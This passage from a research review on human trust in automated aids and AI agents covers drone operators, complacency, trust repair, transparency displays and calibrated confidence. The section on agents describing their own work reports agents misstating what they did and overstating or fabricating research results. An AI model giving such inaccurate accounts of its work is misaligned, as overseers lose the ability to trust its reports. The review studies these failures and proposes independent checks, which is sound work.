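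The second drone experiment tested professionals, and the expected effect mostly did not appear. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) put 22 US Army drone operators in the Army's flight simulator for an hour. The operators searched for a high-value target while a new aid alerted them to possible enemy vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny each alert. The aid was 90% accurate with 10% false positives for 11 operators, and 70% accurate with 30% false positives for the other 11.

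Neither trust questionnaire showed a difference between the groups. Wilson and colleagues had expected an effect of about d = 1.0, based on similar experiments, but found one of less than 0.2. But on two single questions, operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. The first of these answers also shows that users blur the four properties, since the researchers had changed the aid's accuracy and operators reported a change in its consistency.

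This is weak evidence that reliability doesn't matter. The pandemic stopped recruitment well short of the planned 34 people, and a comparison of 11 people with 11 would miss even a true effect of d = 1.0 about four times in ten. The set-up may also have reduced the effect. Operators had to check every alert anyway, so a false one added little work, and nobody saw both versions of the aid. A person who has only used a 70% aid may not realise that a much better one is possible. Wilson and colleagues also recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggested targets, but they report no comparison between the two groups.

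The gap in trust between the two aids was largest among the most tired operators (5.02 points, against 0.41 among the least tired). All of them took part in the evening, after a working day of more than 12 hours. With 22 people split into six groups, this result could easily be due to chance, but it fits two earlier studies that Wilson and colleagues cite, in which tired or sleep-deprived operators became more sensitive to a system's failures. Many people would have expected tired operators to rely more on whatever help they have.

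A good record doesn't guarantee that operators will use a feature, either. Wilson and colleagues mention Army operators who refuse to use the Shadow drone's highly reliable automatic landing and instead land it by hand, which involves a long checklist and more chances for human error. Making the automatic landing more accurate would probably do little for these operators because they don't use it.

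### False alarms, misses and aids that do harm

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. Developers often choose the balance between these errors, because lowering the alarm threshold catches more real threats but also causes more false alarms.

Operators who get many false alarms learn to ignore alarms, as in the earlier fault-detector example. After a miss, they may still pay attention to alarms, but they can't relax when there are none, so they go back to watching the raw video. Users also discover false alarms sooner, because checking an alarm exposes a false one within seconds, while a miss may stay hidden until a vehicle that nobody flagged turns up somewhere it shouldn't be. Users are therefore likely to know the false-alarm rate much better than the miss rate, and a detector tuned to raise few alarms may seem better than it is.

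Wilson and colleagues cite research in which both kinds of error reduced trust and performance. They also cite an inspection study in which trust differed between conservative and risky systems but not between systems with different error rates. If that result holds elsewhere, a developer who reports only overall accuracy omits whether the system is conservative or risky, which is what users react to.

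An aid can be bad enough that people would do better without it, but the threshold depends on the user as well as the aid. Users A and B from the earlier example both follow 90% of right advice, but A follows 80% of wrong advice and B only 20%. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, both when working alone and when setting the advice aside.

| | Alone | With an aid that is right 70% of the time | With an aid that is right 90% of the time |
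|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 80% | 73% | 90% |
| User B | 80% | 88% | 95% |

The 70% aid makes A worse and B better. A needs an aid that is right at least 78% of the time to break even, while B can benefit from one that is right only 47% of the time. Anything that helps users tell good advice from bad therefore lowers the accuracy an aid needs to be worth using. This calculation excludes the time B spends checking, which might cancel out the gain on a busy shift.

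The grammar task in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues was an extreme case because the AI was less accurate than guessing. Participants had to decide whether a sentence was correct, so guessing would have been right half the time, while the AI was right 30% of the time. Participants rightly handed over fewer decisions in this task than in the other two.

### Why better systems get less attention

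People watch a system less when it rarely fails, so they catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Researchers call this complacency, and it can cancel out some or all of the benefit of making a system more reliable.

Improving an autonomous system can let more errors through if its operator starts checking less carefully. Suppose a planner gets 100 of every 1,000 routes wrong and the operator catches 80 of them, so 20 bad routes are flown. If developers halve the error rate and the operator, seeing fewer mistakes, catches only half of the 50 bad routes, then 25 are flown. With only 10 bad routes per 1,000, at most 10 could be flown even if the operator stopped checking. The danger is therefore in the middle range, where a system is reliable enough that people check it less but still makes enough errors that they need to check it.

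Hussein and colleagues' swarm result fits this account, as do the monitoring experiments in which busy people missed failures they would otherwise have caught. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites an older experiment in which participants kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

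Complacency can be a reasonable choice. If a check costs $1 of an operator's time and a bad route costs $5,000, checking is worth it as long as more than one route in 5,000 is bad. Below that rate, a sensible operator would stop. But she can't tell from experience whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and an organisation that relies on her as a safeguard may not notice that she has stopped. More automation doesn't let the organisation use less skilled operators, either. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot missile system, which concluded that complex technology increases the need for expert operators.

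Higher accuracy doesn't remove the need for features that point people to the remaining errors, and may make it more urgent. Hussein and colleagues conclude that where people must stay involved in decisions, the design needs transparency, especially when a swarm is highly reliable.

### When errors happen and how bad they are

Users can trust two systems with the same error rate differently because of when the errors occur and how serious their consequences are. Researchers disagree about whether early or late errors reduce trust more.

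Freel and colleagues gave 364 people the role of either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or one in between. A separate group of 117 people had already judged which mistakes were severe. Participants rated their trust once, from 1 to 5, after the final image.

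Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. In the military role, a severe mistake at the end left trust 0.85 points lower than no mistake at all. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Timing alone made much less difference, with average trust at 3.11 after a mistake on the first image and 3.01 after one on the last.

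In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing advice from an algorithm. Their trust fell after an error, whether it came early or late, and recovered quickly. They became less willing to follow the advice only when the error came early. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a run of good advice builds trust, which makes people more tolerant of a later error.

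Much of the conflict comes from when the researchers took their measurements. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw an early mistake then watched 13 correct classifications before rating anything, while those who saw a late one gave their rating straight away, before its effect could fade. Kahr and colleagues tracked the fall and recovery around each error, so their result deserves more weight for products that people use every day. Freel and colleagues' result deserves more weight for one-off encounters that may end on a failure. Both results are compatible with an early error doing more harm at the time and a late one being fresher in the memory.

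Freel and colleagues' main conclusion, that severe late errors are especially damaging, is also more definite about timing than their data justify. Within the military role, they list no significant difference between a severe first error and a severe last one. When they excluded participants who saw no error, the evidence that timing and severity reinforce each other weakened (p = 0.08).

The same experiment doesn't establish that stakes change how users respond to errors, although Abramson and colleagues conclude that trust collapses in high-stakes settings while users in low-stakes ones forgive. A severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points in the high-stakes role and by 0.55 points in the social media role. The smaller drop wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two drops is too small to show that the settings really differ.

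Other studies also disagree about whether early or late errors damage trust more. Freel and colleagues describe one robot experiment in which a failure at the end of the task damaged trust most, and another in which severe errors at the start did. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that early mistakes reduce trust in an AI system more than later ones. Expertise may explain some of the disagreement. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), first impressions mattered only to participants who knew the subject. Experts who saw the system's errors first started with low trust, and only 8 of 27 described even a slight improvement. Participants without that knowledge may not have recognised the errors.

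A developer could use these effects to raise trust without fixing anything, for example by arranging outputs so that a session ends on an easy success. Freel and colleagues warn against this. A demonstration that mixes easy and hard cases in realistic proportions will probably win less trust on the first day, but it gives new users a fairer idea of how well the system performs.

### Repairing trust after an error

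Trust repair is anything a system says or does after an error to restore trust. Researchers have mostly tested four kinds of message: apologies, explanations, promises and denials. After sending a drone into a storm, for example, a route planner could apologise, explain that its weather data was 40 minutes old, promise to check the age of its data from now on, or deny that the route was unsound and blame something else.

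None of the four types of message used to repair trust after an error works dependably. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, summarise a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, which found mixed results for all four and none that was clearly best. Apologies worked better soon after the error than later, and explanations did less when the error was severe. Promises had inconsistent effects by themselves, and researchers have often tested them together with apologies or explanations. Freel and colleagues cite a study of a social robot in which attempts at repair, including explanations, achieved little after an error with serious consequences. Messages therefore seem to help least after serious errors, when developers would most want them to work.

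Trust also recovers without any message, which makes it hard to test whether a repair message works. In Kahr and colleagues' experiment, trust recovered quickly after isolated errors. A fair test needs a control group that sees the same error and the same good performance afterwards but gets no message. Without that group, researchers may credit an apology for a recovery that the next few correct answers would have produced anyway.

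A fair test should also measure whether people keep using the system after an error, because errors can affect more than trust. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) measured people's trust in human advisers who worked with an AI assistant. Errors in the advice lowered trust and made people less willing to use the adviser or the system again.

Repeated errors change how useful apologies, explanations and promises are. An apology is easy to display and carries little information the first time, and even less by the fifth. An explanation can become more useful if later failures fit it, because users learn when to expect trouble. A promise is the riskiest message, since the next identical failure proves it false and gives users a second reason for doubt. The review that Webb and Hunt summarise doesn't rank the messages separately for first and repeated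 errors, so this ordering is based more on reasoning than on experiments.

People don't always lose more trust with each mistake. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants rated a bathing-assistance robot three times. Their ratings of its reliability, competence and understandability fell when it first made errors. By the third rating, they had nearly returned to their initial levels, although the robot was still making mistakes. The errors may have seemed harmless, in which case participants had good reason to relax. But reliability ratings that rise while errors continue are a poor measure of how reliable the robot is.

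People may forgive failures they can understand. According to the "easy-error hypothesis", trust suffers most when a machine fails at something the user finds easy. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2007 review that suggests this is true for targets that operators consider easy to identify. If the hypothesis is true, developers could start by fixing failures at tasks users find easy, even when other errors are more common.

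In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, Roesler (2023) ran an experiment with an industrial robot arm and 51 people. The robot pointed out moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs from peg to peg without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. After three puzzles without a fault, the robot made a single error. Some participants saw it point out a legal but wrong move that a person might easily make, while others saw it break the rule by pointing out a move that put a larger disc on a smaller one.

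After the errors, trust fell from 85 to 64 on a scale of 100, and perceived reliability from 94 to 66, with no clear difference between the two kinds of error. Participants rated only the robot's purpose, meaning its apparent intentions, higher after the legal mistake (3.38 against 3.05 on a four-point scale). But they were no more likely to say they could have made the legal mistake themselves, so the two errors evidently didn't differ in the way Roesler intended. The sample was also smaller than planned. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against the easy-error hypothesis.

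The size of the fall is more informative. Each puzzle takes at least 15 moves, so participants had seen at least 45 correct directions before the error. They rated the robot's reliability at 66, although it had been right about 98% of the time. This seems to conflict with Biswas and colleagues' finding that people react too little to evidence, but the settings differ. Biswas and colleagues averaged over many successes and failures of systems, most of which erred often. Roesler measured the response to the first error after a perfect record, moments after participants had pressed an emergency button. People may well overreact to a first failure and then underreact to most later evidence.

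### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt argue that trust repair should aim for enough trust for the robot's next task, rather than a return to the former level. They call this "satisficing", which means settling for what is good enough. The trust a team needs depends on the task. For example, letting an unreliable drone fly near civilians takes far more trust than letting a slow rover map an empty building.

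When people trust a robot too little, the team can try to raise trust through repair or better performance. It can also reduce the trust required by giving the robot less autonomy, for instance by having a person steer a drone until it is clear of a crowd. When the robot's abilities no longer match the task, the team should lower trust, perhaps with a timely warning about the robot's limits. Webb and Hunt propose that the team decide before a mission what triggers each change of control. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people override the robot, and respond when trust drifts.

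Lowering autonomy is the most useful of these options for developers, because it reduces the harm an error can do whether or not anyone's attitude changes. The evidence for automatic estimates of trust is much weaker. Webb and Hunt treat fewer overrides as a possible sign of trust, but people can also override less when they are overloaded. In their experiment, 22 people each worked with two robots, and changes in trust correlated with how closely the person and robot moved in step. This falls well short of showing that software can tell when someone trusts a robot too much.

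Aiming for "sufficient" trust also carries a risk, because a mission may require more trust than the robot's ability warrants. Software that raises trust to meet that requirement would then produce overtrust. Webb and Hunt's provision for dampening trust guards against this only if someone measures the robot's ability separately from people's willingness to use it.

Whether developers should try to restore trust after an error depends on what caused it and whether it can happen again. If an operator already knows that her planner gets one route in ten wrong, a single wrong route gives her little reason to trust it less. If she stops using it, reminding her of its overall record is fair because it corrects an overreaction. If the developers have found and fixed a fault, they should tell her what they changed and support the claim with the planner's record since the fix. Denying that the planner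 was at fault is appropriate only when the denial is true, such as when a drone on a good route crashed because a motor failed.

If the fault remains, a message that restores general trust makes users less safe. Suppose the planner still can't handle fog. "Sorry, we're working on it" may lead the operator to accept its routes on foggy mornings again. It would be better to tell her that the planner's routes are unsafe in fog and that she should draw her own until the next update, or to release a version that won't propose routes in fog. She would then trust the planner less in fog and as much as before in other conditions.

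## Showing what the system is doing and why

An operator who knows that her drone planner's routes are unsafe in fog still has to notice when the planner is working from a forecast of clear skies. Transparency, which usually means information about what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, helps her notice. The term covers displays with different purposes. A status display shows where each drone is and where it is going. Reasons explain why the planner chose drone 4 over drone 2. A predicted outcome might be that drone 4 will land at 14:20 with 18% of its charge left. A record lets her check afterwards which route the drone flew and what weather data the planner used. Experiments often add several of these at once, so developers can't always tell from a good result for "transparency" which one to build.

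### Three levels on one screen

Many experiments with unmanned vehicles use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which comes from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report. In Mica Endsley's theory, situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts in a changing environment, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these into three levels of information about the system itself. Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it predicts, including the chance of success and how uncertain the prediction is.

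The table shows how all three levels could appear on an operator's screen when a route planner has to get refrigerated medicine to a clinic. It uses several display ideas that Chen and colleagues collected for people who supervise many vehicles.

| Level | What the operator sees | A mistake she could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what | A dashed line from drone 4 to the clinic, which turns solid when she confirms it; the drone's speed and charge | The line ends at the wrong clinic |
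| 2: why | A large icon for drone 2, which would arrive soonest, but a faded one because it has no cold box; weather data marked "40 minutes old" | The planner is relying on stale weather data |
| 3: what next | Arrival at 14:20; a row of blocks for battery charge, the last of which fall below a red reserve line | The drone would land without enough charge to return |

Without the faded icon, the operator would not know why the planner skipped the nearest drone, and she might overrule a good plan.

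Developers can use the SAT levels separately, unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another. In an emergency, the operator may have time to read only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to add to her workload unless the display also did some of her work, such as calculating the charge left on landing.

They also stated explicitly that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". An operator who sees that the planner is using old weather data should trust its route less. The model is meant to support calibrated trust, so a fair test of it needs a system that is sometimes wrong.

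SAT is a checklist of what to display, mostly about the present and the future. It includes past performance as background to a decision but has no level for a record of what happened on one job, which the user of an AI agent often has to judge. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) later extended the model to transparency in both directions between people and machines, on the grounds that teamwork requires it.

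### Managing several vehicles

The best-known favourable result comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second choice. Each participant carried out eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

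Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. This was encouraging for designers because earlier studies had found that transparency improved performance but also slowed people down and increased their workload.

The rise in trust is harder to interpret than the rise in performance. The agent was wrong equally often at every level, so participants came to trust it more without it getting any better. That is an improvement only if they had trusted it too little before. The set-up also suits transparency particularly well. An operator who has read the intelligence report and can see what the agent considered is well placed to notice that it left the report out, but she would find it much harder to catch an error in something she knows nothing about.

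Adding information about uncertainty seems to affect trust and performance differently. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), it did not raise operators' trust any further. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a similar interface. Usability appeared to fall when the display included uncertainty, but operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface.

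### Reliability and transparency in one experiment

Researchers have to vary both the quality of the system and the quality of its display to separate their effects. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) did this with 193 people, mostly students, at the University of Western Australia.

Each participant completed 120 missions by choosing between two unmanned vehicles. They compared the vehicles on arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, and the importance of these measures changed from mission to mission. Hazards on a vehicle's path, such as thunderstorms, altered its figures. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. Participants had 60 seconds to pick a plan and say whether the aid's information was accurate.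 They learned the right answers after every mission.

The aid was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the other half. It sometimes left out a hazard or miscalculated a hazard's effect. Some of these errors were harmless, but others led it to recommend the wrong vehicle.

With medium transparency, participants saw which vehicle the aid rated better on each measure and bars for the final scores. With high transparency, they also saw the calculation: the starting score, a symbol for each hazard the aid had included, and the amount it had added or subtracted. If the aid left out a thunderstorm, participants with high transparency could see that a symbol was missing, while those with medium transparency saw only a bar of slightly the wrong length. Gegoff and colleagues roughly match medium transparency to SAT levels 1 and 2 and high transparency to all three, although a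 worked calculation is arguably as much a reason as a prediction.

The table gives the averages wherever the difference was statistically significant, with partial eta squared in brackets.

| | Aid 65% reliable → 90% reliable | Medium → high transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.30 → 3.14 (0.26) | No significant difference |
| Time for a correct decision | 17.2 → 14.3 seconds (0.07) | 18.0 → 13.5 seconds (0.15) |
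| Right plan accepted and information judged correctly | 88% → 93% (0.12) | 88% → 94% (0.13) |
| Wrong plan rejected | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | No significant difference | 57.6 → 53.0 (0.02) |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 56.3 → 68.7 (0.15) | 60.3 → 64.8 (0.02) |

Reliability raised trust by 0.84 points. Transparency had no detectable effect on trust, but people reached correct decisions a quarter faster with it. An experiment of this size could have missed a small effect of transparency on trust, but given the spread of the scores, a true difference of much more than 0.3 points is unlikely.

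So a feature can improve how people use a system without making them trust it more. At the end, people rated their trust in the aid in general, and its overall record was the same with either display. The better display helped them judge whether the aid was right on a particular mission. A company that chose between the displays by trust score would have had no reason to pick the better one.

Transparency also reduced the effect of low reliability on performance. With medium transparency, participants did much worse on correct plans when the aid was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable (d = 1.06). With high transparency, there was no detectable gap. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented participants from rejecting good advice. That probably slightly overstates the result, because participants also had to judge the aid's information correctly to succeed. Someone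 who accepted the right vehicle but overlooked a harmless miscalculation was scored as failing. Some of the benefit may therefore come from participants spotting more errors rather than rejecting fewer good plans. Mission difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, which also appeared in the 90 missions that were identical for everyone.

With the 90% aid, higher transparency did not help participants catch wrong plans. They rejected 65% of them at high transparency and 67% at medium. In the high-transparency groups, participants caught fewer wrong plans from the 90% aid than from the 65% aid (65% against 76%). This looks like complacency, which the more detailed display did not prevent.

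The results don't establish that transparency made complacency worse, because the test for that effect was not significant (p = 0.12). The 90% reliable aid gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and not every inaccuracy led to a wrong plan, so each person's rejection rate is based on only a few decisions. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with a reliable aid looked at the extra information less carefully, but without eye-tracking they couldn't rule out that people looked at it and didn't understand it.

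Hussein and colleagues advise adding transparency to highly reliable swarms. Gegoff and colleagues' experiment does not support that advice, at least for people who can already see some of the system's reasons. However, the experiment's participants were novices, and a professional who knows how a thunderstorm affects a drone might benefit more from the same display.

### How much detail

Transparency raised trust in Mercado and colleagues' experiment but not in Gegoff and colleagues'. The comparisons differed, though. Gegoff and colleagues left out the most basic kind of display because it had consistently done badly in earlier work. They describe an earlier swarm experiment in which people who had transparency information trusted the swarm more than people who had none. Perhaps the first few reasons produce most of the gain in trust and further detail adds little.

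*Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (Wang, 2023) is a dissertation on drones that search for people lost in the wilderness. Participants used software that planned drone routes and assigned search areas, and Wang varied how much detail the screen gave about the software. In the first study, trust rose with more detail and then levelled off. Wang suggests that people may take any reasonable disclosure as a sign of goodwill. If so, an explanation can raise trust just by being there, which is another reason not to judge explanations by trust scores.

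Participants made the most accurate decisions with the most detailed screen, but they also took the longest. They felt they understood the system best with a moderate amount of detail. This finding may not be reliable, because the most detailed screen got the highest ratings for transparency in Wang's second study.

More detail slowed people down in Wang's experiment but sped them up in Gegoff and colleagues'. Gegoff and colleagues credit their use of icons and graphs, since most earlier studies had used text. Their extra detail probably also helped because it consisted of arithmetic that participants would otherwise have had to do in their heads. It may help developers to ask whether each new item on the screen saves the operator a step or gives her one more thing to read. For example, a list of every weather station the planner consulted would give her more to read, while a mark on the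 one station that has stopped reporting would save her from having to look for it.

Wang also tried a screen that adjusted its level of detail to the user's trust from moment to moment. Trust grew about as fast as with full detail and reached about the same level, while people had less to read. This is a promising way to save attention, but basing the amount of detail on the user's trust seems risky because that trust may be wrong. It would be safer to show more detail when the decision is unusual or a mistake would be serious.

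### Explanations and the cost of checking

An honest explanation of why a system makes mistakes can still lead people to trust it too much. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, studied an aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers in photographs. People who had seen the aid make errors distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had an explanation of why it might err. With the explanation, they trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. An explanation such as "it sometimes mistakes shadows for people" makes an error seem understandable, which can easily make it seem less important.

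Information about a system can also make people's beliefs about it more accurate without changing their behaviour. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, described by Mehrotra and colleagues, such information helped people judge an expert system's reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

A recurring worry with newer AI systems is that explanations make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is right. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found this effect, much as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did. Part of the problem is that an explanation for a wrong answer usually looks much like an explanation for a right one. For example, "This route avoids the airport and stays within the wind limit" reads the same whether the wind data is fresh or six hours old.

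Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from checking it. On this view, most explanations fail to prevent overreliance because reading and checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task from scratch. Explanations that make checking much easier should reduce overreliance, and some did in the maze-solving experiments.

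Suppose, for example, that one route in ten is bad and a bad route adds 20 minutes to the operator's work. A check that would catch a bad route is then worth up to two minutes of her time. If the only way to check is to redraw the route by hand, which takes five minutes, she would be right to accept the route without checking it. If the screen lays the route over a live wind map and she can compare the two in 20 seconds, she should check every time. The sentence about the wind limit saves her no time, because she would still have to look up the wind herself.

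Gegoff and colleagues' experiment is a reasonable test of this reply, although they didn't design it as one. Their high-transparency display reduced the effort of checking, since a missing symbol is easier to spot than a bar of the wrong length. Participants also had to judge the information on every mission and could earn a bonus for doing well. They got faster and did better on right plans, as we would expect if the argument were right. But they caught no more of the wrong plans, and the argument is mainly about catching those.

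### Reading what an agent did

Checking an AI agent is a bigger job, because an agent that books travel or gathers prices may take dozens of steps. It usually leaves a trace, which records its actions, screenshots and written reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can use traces to find an agent's mistakes. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm and Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser.

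In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive. Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but didn't follow them up, including one who saw that it wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

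The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with clickable citations, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each design had its own set of tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. The specification also took the longest to use.

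Participants' comments about their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and frequently it had been. An agent can visit the right site, open the right page and still copy the wrong price, and a flowchart of its steps will look fine. But participants also felt lost when they couldn't see the process at all, and they went back to the full trace more often with the specification.

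For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked each requirement and assumption to the matching part of the trace, with highlighted text and screenshots. This is close to an ideal test of making answers easier to check. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half with the ordinary trace and half with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages and average ratings.

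| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of errors as before, but about 40 seconds sooner. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% because people no longer rejected two correct answers.

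The confidence ratings are worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who had accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who had accepted a right one. That doubt is useful because it might lead someone to check again before paying for the tickets. With the new interface, this doubt disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements were the cause. They had prepared the notes by hand to follow the agent's reasoning, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface ticked it.

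These results are rough because there were only 12 participants. The confidence interval for the time saving includes zero, and the one for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. The finished runs came from GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they also take on longer jobs, which produce longer traces to read.

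Still, the argument for making checks easier now seems only partly right. Easier checks save time on errors that people would have caught anyway, but they help people catch new ones only if they lead them to where the error is. Participants in this study tended to check what was easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. An interface that displays "youth price not found, estimated at $20" shows people which figure is uncertain, whereas a highlighted screenshot that supports a correct step only gives them another reason to agree.

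### Watching an agent while it works

Users can also follow the trace live and step in before the agent finishes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, 10 of whom often watched the agent for errors. Watching sometimes helped them catch mistakes, as when one participant stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the traces illegible, and one without a technical background said "I basically trust it", having given up trying to evaluate them.

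Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel beside the main chat in which a second assistant reads the agent's run and lists the decisions the agent is making. In a study with 16 people who made web apps and videos, participants felt more involved and switched away less. They also noticed decisions their instructions had left open, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product.

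Showing an agent's assumptions matters because many agent "errors" are guesses about what the user wanted. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, where residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one of them because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A more accurate agent still wouldn't know where the family lives, but a list of its assumptions would at least let the family correct it, ideally while they can still edit the plan.

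Participants reported more mental workload with the panel. They didn't mind thinking harder about their own project, but they also spent effort working out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the main chat, especially when a suggestion was about something several steps ahead. A short list about the agent's current step would probably keep most of the panel's benefit.

### When the agent describes its own work

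Every display that takes its information from the agent repeats the agent's mistakes about itself. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research showing that language models' explanations may not match the process that produced their answers.

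An agent's summary can mislead even when the work is important and the reader is an expert. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups overstated their results, so a manager who read only the write-ups would have thought much better of the agents than the experiments justified. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of GPT-5.6 "fabricating research results" in its safety documentation for the model.

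Developers can address this by putting the agent's claims next to evidence that the agent didn't write. A longer explanation wouldn't fix the problem, because the same system would write it. For the pizza order, the evidence is the contents of the shop's own cart. For a drone, it is the satellite-navigation track of its flight, drawn over the planned route. For a research agent, it is a score from a separate program that reruns the final experiment. Users can check all of these quickly, and a false claim shows up as a mismatch.

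Where no such evidence exists, the display should at least mark which statements come from the agent. A green tick should mean that something other than the agent has confirmed the step. If only the agent has reported the step, a label such as "reported by the agent, not checked" is less reassuring than a tick but more accurate.

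## Stating confidence and limits

A label such as "reported by the agent, not checked" marks a statement that nobody has confirmed, but it doesn't show how likely the statement is to be wrong. Displayed confidence is a number, word or graphic that shows how likely the system is to be right in a particular case.

A general assurance of reliability doesn't help users decide which outputs to check. If a drone route planner is right nine times in ten and its manual describes it as "90% reliable", the operator has no reason to doubt one route more than another. With time to check 20 routes out of 100, she will find about two of the ten bad ones. Suppose the planner instead marks 80 routes "95%" and the other 20 "70%", and both figures are accurate. Four of the 80 routes are bad, and so are six of the 20. She can now find six bad routes by checking the 20 doubtful ones, although the planner is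 no more accurate than before.

### What a calibrated score promises

If a confidence score is statistically calibrated, about 80 of every 100 outputs marked 80% are right. Nalisnick and colleagues use a formal definition in which the score for a case must equal the average probability of being right across the group of cases it belongs to.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Developers group past outputs by stated confidence, find the gap between that confidence and the share of correct outputs in each group, and average the gaps. If 70 of 100 outputs marked 80% were right, and 60 of 100 marked 60% were right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

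Low calibration error isn't enough, because a planner that is right 90% of the time could print "90%" beside every route and have zero error. Its confidence scores also have to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that this property will be critical in helping people judge when to take an AI's advice.

Developers can test both properties on old data without involving users, but calibrated trust also depends on whether the operator follows the scores.

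### Pilots, radar images and drones

The best evidence from experts comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

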